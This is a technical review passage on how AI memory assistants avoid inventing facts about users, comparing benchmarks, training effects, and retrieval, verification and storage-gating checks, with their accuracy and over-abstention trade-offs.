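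*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) compares abstention among the largest commercial models. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the correct answer among the options and then with a wrong answer in its place. With the correct answer present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63.0%, with ChatGPT Astra abstaining most often. The Claude models abstained on 36.1% to 48.5% of questions and the Gemini models on 6.0% to 6.4%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear only for ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

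Current models differ greatly in how often they abstain, but for most of them the rate barely changes when the correct answer is removed from the options. Some abstentions when the correct answer is present may be reasonable, because a model might be unable to identify it. But a high abstention rate alone is not evidence that a model can detect a missing answer.

*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) comes closer to a memory system because its models answer from retrieved text. Most of them declined when the text was incomplete, but they often invented answers to ambiguous questions that general knowledge could seem to settle, which is when parametric intrusion occurs. Over-abstention varied from 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.5% for GPT-5 to 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, which was also among the best at declining when it should. Developers have since replaced all three models. None of these benchmarks gives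 a model a record of its user.

### When training reinforces a model's own guesses

Rewarding only the final answer has the further side effect of reinforcing everything the model wrote on the way to it, as Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) point out in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. In their example, a model asked for the world's highest mountain considers a false statement about Everest's location, rejects it and answers correctly. Training then makes the whole text more likely, including the false statement.

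One study trained six open models on trivia and on questions about a set of stories, and collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers. It then used multiple-choice questions to test how often later versions of each model chose those statements. The rate rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 points for unrewarded false statements from questions outside the training set.

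The models learned statements they had retracted almost as strongly as statements they had not retracted, with a difference of at most 0.18 points. The effect was greatest on the hardest questions, where a rare correct answer receives the most reinforcement. When "None of the above" was the right choice, the models selected it 7.23 points less often after training reinforced the false statement. Limiting how far training can move a model from its starting point, a common safeguard, reduced the memorisation by only about half a point.

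A multiple-choice test cannot measure how often a model would produce these statements unprompted, and none of the questions was personal. But the mechanism could undermine training meant to prevent intrusion. A model asked for a user's favourite book might consider *Atomic Habits* in its reasoning, reject it for lack of evidence and abstain. Rewarding the abstention would also reinforce the text that linked the title to the question. Over thousands of simulated users, such training could make the model more likely to abstain, but also more likely to name that book when it fails to abstain. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest supervising the reasoning as well as the answer, though they note that penalising every false statement could stop a model from exploring ideas and correcting itself.

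### Training against intrusion directly

Of these methods, Fang and colleagues' refusal examples come closest to training against intrusion, because they require a model to decline questions about facts the user never gave. But a model can learn from them to decline certain kinds of question without checking any memory, as the distilled adapter seems to have done.

Kim and colleagues' design, which pairs the same question with different texts, offers a way around this for text memory. A developer could ask "What is my favourite book?" with a record that names a book, a record that mentions reading but names no book, and an empty record. Because the question would be the same each time, the model would have to use the record to decide whether to answer. For an adapter, the equivalent would be to train on many simulated users, only some of whom had named a book.

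The scoring would also have to treat a lucky guess as an error, as Do Rosario and colleagues did when they tested commercial systems. Suppose a supported right answer scores 1, an abstention on an unsupported question scores 0.3, and any unsupported claim about the user scores 0. An unsupported "yes" to the question about Ines's phone then scores 0 even if it is true, so the model scores higher by abstaining, however confident it is. Simulated users make this scoring possible because the developer knows what each record contains.

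Fang and colleagues' results suggest that training only on refusals would make a model abstain too often. The training set would therefore need many questions that can be answered from the user's record, including some with unusual answers, such as that the user has no phone. It would also need questions about the world paired with an empty record, so that the model does not learn to decline "What is the capital of Portugal?" when it has no information about the user.

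The test should cover whole subjects that were left out of training. Suppose a model trained on questions about food, work and family, but never on books. If it still declined to name a user's favourite book when the record was empty, it would probably have learned to consult the record. A model that declined only on the subjects it trained on would have learned a list of topics to avoid.

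## Checks around the model that enforce abstention

Many developers build a memory system on a commercial model whose weights they cannot change. They can still add checks around the model, at any point from when a question arrives to when the system saves something from the exchange. Each check can stop a guess, but it can also block an answer that the stored memories support.

### Sorting questions before the search

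In Deng's experiments, an adapter recalled more facts than retrieval did, but retrieval was far better at abstaining. A system with both could send each question to whichever is likely to handle it better. Deng compared five ways of choosing between them on 240 questions about 20 simulated users. Three use signals from the answering model, and two are classifiers that use only the question as input.

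| Basis for the choice | F1, Qwen3-4B | F1, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| How concentrated the next-word probabilities are | 0.579 | 0.569 |
| The model's rating of whether its answer is true | 0.491 | 0.078 |
| Agreement between five attempts | 0.479 | 0.690 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.638 | 0.709 |
| DistilBERT, a small language model | 0.660 | 0.718 |

The two classifiers scored highest on both models, and the word-count classifier did almost as well as DistilBERT. On Llama, their lead over checking for agreement is only two or three points, which is too small to establish with 240 questions. The model's rating of its own answers failed on Llama, where it sent 99.2% of questions to the adapter.

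These classifiers choose a source but do not decide whether to abstain. They also benefit from the telltale wording of Deng's questions. Fang and colleagues had little success with the same idea on HaluMem. Always choosing the better of adapter and retrieval would have raised accuracy from 59.9% to 69.3%, but a classifier using the question and its similarity to stored memories gained at most 0.9 points. The similarity of the closest memory was about 0.74 whether the adapter's answer was right or wrong.

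A question classifier might be more useful for deciding whether a question is about the user. The system could then apply strict checks to "What is my favourite book?" and let the model answer "What is the capital of Portugal?" from world knowledge. The main risk is a question like "What should I read next?", which mentions the user but allows an answer from general knowledge.

### Retrieving fewer and better-matched memories

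MEMGUARD, the system built by Ha and colleagues, keeps lasting facts, events, and habits or rules in three separate stores. For each question, a language model estimates how useful each store will be, and the system retrieves 20 entries, divided among the stores in proportion to those estimates. If the estimates for Ines's question are 80%, 15% and 5%, it retrieves 16 facts, 3 events and 1 habit. It then follows recorded links from these entries to related ones, gives entries reached through more links a lower score, and keeps the 20 with the highest scores. An event such as a colleague lending Ines a crime novel is therefore less likely to reach the model as evidence of her tastes.

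The table gives the share of LoCoMo's adversarial questions that each system handled correctly.

| Answering model | A-Mem | MEMGUARD | MEMGUARD, following up to two links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.83% | 89.46% | 90.13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.35% | 75.11% | 76.46% |

MEMGUARD's lead fell from 20.6 to 10.8 points with the newer model. The judge also changed, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1, so stricter grading may explain some of the drop in scores.

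Shorter prompts, rather than separate stores, could account for much of MEMGUARD's lead over A-Mem. A-Mem put an average of 7,244 tokens of memories in the prompt, while MEMGUARD put in 1,297 with GPT-4o-mini and 1,605 with GPT-4.1-mini. When Ha and colleagues let MEMGUARD retrieve more entries, its overall accuracy rose but it abstained less reliably on unanswerable questions. They did not test the system's parts separately on unanswerable questions.

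On PerLTQA, another benchmark of personal memory, separating memories into stores, on its own, reduced accuracy from 76.30% to 69.71% because it split up related evidence. Choosing stores for each question raised accuracy to 74.18%, and following links raised it to 79.44%. A router that picks the wrong store can therefore hide the right answer. Writing ten entries also takes 17.8 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for MemOS.

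MEMGUARD fills its budget even when no entry is relevant, and it does not control what the model writes. If Ines has never named a book, the model still receives 20 entries about her and can answer *Atomic Habits*.

### Requiring a record for every answer

*REMORA* specifies a rule for the composition stage. The model may answer only from the retrieved records, the answer must come with a citation to them, and if they do not support an answer the assistant must reply that the memory is not available. The published algorithm enforces the rule in four steps:

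1. Score the stored records by shared words, similar meaning, links to named people or things, and closeness in time or place, then keep the best few.
2. Decline if there are no records or if the best score is below a threshold.
3. Otherwise, have the model write an answer from the records, and shorten it.
4. Decline if the answer does not follow from the records. If it does, attach the citations.

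The working system has no score threshold, and none of its published prompts tests whether an answer follows from the records. Abstention depends on an instruction to the model, which includes "Do not invent personal details."

The missing threshold would not be easy to add, because the working system combines its searches by rank. A record *m* receives

*S*(*m*) = Σ 1 / (60 + *r*ₛ(*m*)),

where *r*ₛ(*m*) is its position in the results of search *s*. The top record in any list contributes 1/61, whether it matches the question closely or hardly at all. A minimum value of *S* would therefore mostly measure how many searches returned the same record. To detect an irrelevant result, the threshold would have to apply to a measure of the match itself, such as the similarity between vectors.

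The developers have not measured how well the rule works. They built a test of 25 conversations and 250 questions, 70 of them unanswerable, but published no results for retrieval, abstention or whether answers follow from the records. None of the 70 unanswerable questions names a person or thing from its conversation, so the test will not measure how the system handles tempting but irrelevant details. In a pilot with ten people who reported memory difficulties, every session included a question about something the system had never recorded, but the published observations do not include how often the system declined to answer.

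The measured results are for speech recognition. The system got 5.70% of words wrong on clear recordings and 10.58% with loud background noise. When it made an error, it usually wrote a different word and seldom dropped one, so the record was fluent but false. The rule doesn't protect against such errors, because if the system mishears the name of Ines's medicine, an answer that follows the record exactly will still be wrong.

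### Checking whether the evidence is sufficient

*MemMA* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate check before the model answers. A planning model reads the question and the retrieved memories and labels the question "answerable" or "not answerable". If the evidence is insufficient, it describes what is missing, and another model writes a new search. For a question about when someone had visited a museum, the planner in an early version identified the date as the missing detail. Searches without this guidance only rephrased the question and returned memories of parks and beaches.

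On 152 LoCoMo questions, the accuracy of one version of the system rose from 78.95% with no extra searches to 85.53% with two, then fell to 81.58% with four. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to searches that move away from the question.

In MemMA, the label determines whether the model searches again, not whether it abstains. Once it has used up its searches (three in the main tests), the model answers even if the planner still labels the question unanswerable. The LoCoMo tests left out all the adversarial questions, so they don't measure abstention. A developer could turn the check into a safeguard by making the assistant decline after the last failed search. For the question about Ines's favourite book, however, each extra search would add loosely related entries to the prompt, and Ha and colleagues' results suggest that this makes abstention less reliable.

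### Checking the answer after the model writes it

Fang and colleagues check the answer itself, using a method they call verify-then-regenerate. The user's adapter answers first. The system then searches a text store twice, once using the question and once using the answer. A verifier compares the answer with the entries found by the second search and gives one of three verdicts:

- *Supported*: the answer stands.
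- *Conflicting*: the entries contradict the answer.
- *Unsupported*: the entries do not establish the answer.

After a conflicting or unsupported verdict, the base model answers again without the adapter, using the entries from both searches. If the adapter names *Atomic Habits*, a search for that title should find nothing to support it, and the base model should then abstain.

The table compares the distilled adapter with and without this step on the 1,438 HaluMem questions. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

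| Question category (number) | Adapter alone | With the check | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recall (311) | 54.3% | 59.2% | +15 |
| Conflict with a recorded fact (304) | 76.0% | 66.1% | −30 |
| Facts that changed (94) | 29.8% | 35.1% | +5 |
| Several steps of reasoning (79) | 24.1% | 36.7% | +10 |
| Generalisation and application (311) | 44.1% | 53.4% | +29 |
| Boundary (339) | 81.7% | 99.4% | +60 |
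| Overall (1,438) | 59.9% | 66.1% | +89 |

Boundary questions account for two-thirds of the 6.2-point gain. About a dozen of those 60 extra correct answers may be abstentions that the judge had wrongly marked incorrect before.

The loss is on questions that misstate a recorded fact, an error the adapter had learned to correct. Most of it probably arose when the verifier rejected a good correction and the base model had to answer from text, because text retrieval alone got only 58.6% of these questions right.

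The verifier rejected the adapter's answers to all 339 boundary questions, including about 277 that the adapter had already correctly declined to answer. The final reply to a boundary question therefore always came from the base model reading text. The verifier accepted only 37.9% of answers overall, so it also rejected about half of the answers to answerable questions. It seems to work mainly by rejecting many answers and relying on a good fallback, rather than by detecting guesses precisely.

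Verify-then-regenerate also worked on LoCoMo's adversarial questions, handling 73.1% correctly, compared with at most 10.6% for the adapter and each of the text systems. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 60.4%. Because the verifier searches for the finished claim, it may detect that a misleading detail belongs to someone else.

The check works poorly when the store keeps outdated entries alongside their replacements. When Fang and colleagues merged these entries, the share of "conflicting" verdicts fell from a third to about 1%. The system also does not verify the second answer, so a guess by the base model would reach the user. The score of 99.4% suggests that this rarely happened on HaluMem's boundary questions.

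### Keeping guesses out of the store

None of these checks helps if the store already contains a guess. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) therefore checks each new fact before saving it. A language model rates how well the source supports the fact, from 0 to 1. It does this five times, and the system saves the fact if the average rating is at least 0.7.

The gate was tested with false facts made by changing one detail in true facts from existing conversations, so that "moved from Sweden" became "moved from Germany". Contamination is the share of saved facts that are false, which is 50% if the system saves everything. The results below are for Qwen2.5-32B, and the share of false facts saved is calculated from the other figures.

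| Source of the facts | True facts saved | False facts saved | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo (50 pairs) | 58% | About 30% | 34.1% |
| Multi-Session Chat (41 pairs) | 93% | About 54% | 36.7% |
| Short synthetic texts (1,000 pairs) | 100% | About 1% | 1.2% |

The gate worked almost perfectly on short texts that state each fact plainly. On LoCoMo, where speakers often imply facts or spread them over several messages, the gate rejected 42% of the true facts. An assistant that loses a fact this way will later abstain on a question it could have answered. A stronger model, Llama 3.3 70B, reduced contamination on LoCoMo to 19.0% but still rejected 32% of the true facts.

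Parametric knowledge can also mislead the gate. Zhang and Li warn that the checking model may consistently accept a plausible false claim if judging it requires knowledge missing from the source. A more basic problem arises if the source includes the assistant's replies. Once the assistant has told Ines that her favourite book is *Atomic Habits*, the conversation fully supports an entry with that title. To keep such guesses out, the gate would have to check facts about Ines only against her own messages.

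Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari (2026), in *AgentMemGate*, deal with systems that record a user's plans as facts. In their example, a user mentions thinking about moving to Seattle and later asks for a booking "near where I live". If the system has already changed the user's home city to Seattle, it will book in the wrong place. Their gate classifies each statement as a speculation, a completed event, a correction or something else. It keeps speculations outside the main store, then saves or discards them based on later messages.

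Sharma and colleagues defined contamination as the share of abandoned or still-open plans that the system recorded as current facts. With an extractor that takes statements literally, the gate reduced contamination from 87.5% to zero on their main benchmark, and accuracy on a final question about each user rose from 65% to 95%. The zero is based on 40 plans, so the true rate could be as high as about 9%. On a harder set of conversations, contamination with the gate was 3.4% to 5.7%. Many realistic plans in that set never reached the gate because they matched no field in the user's profile.

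This gate would stop "I might read *Atomic Habits* next" from becoming a record of what Ines has read. It does not test whether an ordinary statement is true, so it would not by itself catch a guess that the system extracted as a current fact.

Gates can only keep entries out of the store, so they can't recover facts that the writing stage misses. MemMA looks for these missing facts by writing five test questions after each conversation and trying to answer them from the store. When an answer is wrong, it adds or rewrites an entry. In one test it repaired 59 of the 64 gaps it found, so the assistant should have to guess at or decline fewer questions.

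### Remembering which questions had no answer

A system could also save lessons from past unanswerable questions. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. With each of four memory methods, the agents built up lessons from 200 questions and then answered new ones, half of them unanswerable. Declining to answer or asking for clarification counted as an acceptable reply to an unanswerable question.

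On average across the four methods and two datasets, the lessons raised DeepSeek-V3.2's acceptable replies by 11.27 points and lowered its accuracy on answerable questions by 2.14 points. For Qwen3-235B, acceptable replies rose by only 2.93 points and accuracy fell by 2.54. Lessons from one dataset often made an agent more cautious on another, but did not reliably improve its combined score.

Fixed guidance written by people had a larger effect than the lessons. On one dataset, it raised DeepSeek's acceptable replies from 19.5% to 60.7% but lowered its accuracy from 51.0% to 44.7%. Adding the lessons to this guidance made DeepSeek even more cautious and reduced its accuracy further, to between 38.0% and 41.8%.

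Saved lessons carry an extra risk in personal memory, because a question about a user can become answerable later. If the system saves "Ines's favourite book is unknown" and she names one a week later, the old lesson could make the system decline the question even though the answer is now in its store. A general instruction to look for a record before answering does not become outdated in this way.

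### Asking the user, or giving a general answer

A bare refusal is rarely the most helpful reply. The assistant could instead say, "You haven't told me your favourite book. What is it?" Asking suits personal questions unusually well because the user often knows the missing fact, and the system can save the answer in the user's own words. But a leading question such as "Is it *Atomic Habits*?" reintroduces the guess, and the system would save it as a record if the user said "yes" without paying attention.

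Asking the user doesn't help when they want to recover something they have forgotten. If Ines asks what dose her doctor mentioned, she cannot supply the answer, and a guess could harm her. The assistant should say that it has no record of the dose and suggest checking the prescription or calling the surgery. Frequent questions would also become tiresome, so it makes sense to ask only when the answer would affect what the assistant does next. Tan and colleagues' measure combines refusals with requests for clarification, so it cannot show which works better.

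The assistant can also offer clearly labelled general knowledge. For example, "I don't know your favourite, but *Atomic Habits* is popular if you're looking for something to read" makes no claim about Ines, whereas "You'd probably say *Atomic Habits*" makes one despite the hedge. The system must also keep the suggestion out of her record, because the stage that writes the record could drop the label and save the title as one of her interests. A strict judge may mark even a well-labelled suggestion as an invention, which gives developers who optimise for benchmark scores a reason to leave it out.

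### One question through every check

Suppose Ines asks "What is my favourite book?" In one version of her history she has never named a book, and in the other she once said "Nothing beats *Middlemarch*", which implies a favourite without using the word. The table shows what happens to both versions at each check, with MemMA's label triggering abstention.

| Check | No book named: how it stops *Atomic Habits* | *Middlemarch* mentioned: how it could block the right answer |
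|---|---|---|
| Question classifier | Marks the question as personal, so the answer needs a record | Sends the question to a source that has lost the fact |
| Separate stores | Leave out the event of the borrowed crime novel | Miss her remark if the system stored it as an event |
| Sufficiency check | Finds no favourite and declines after the last search | Declines if every search misses the remark |
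| Record-only rule | Tells the model to decline because no record names a favourite | Makes the model decline because the record does not say "favourite" |
| Answer verification | Finds nothing that supports the title | Rejects the title, and the second answer is a refusal |
| Gate on saving | Keeps the guess out of the store if an earlier check missed it | Rejected her remark months ago because she only implied the preference |

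If the store already holds *Atomic Habits* from an earlier guess, a citation could help Ines notice the mistake only if it linked to the original conversation, where she could see that the assistant had named the book first.

When Ines asks whether she owns a phone, the record-only rule and the verifier would also stop an unsupported "yes" that a confidence threshold would let through.

Adding checks reduces guesses but increases over-abstention. Suppose each of three checks stops 80% of guesses and wrongly blocks 5% of supported answers. If their errors were independent, fewer than 1% of guesses would get past all three, but the system would block about 14% of supported answers. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, especially if one language model performs every check. For example, a model that guesses a familiar title may also judge that title plausible when it reviews the answer.
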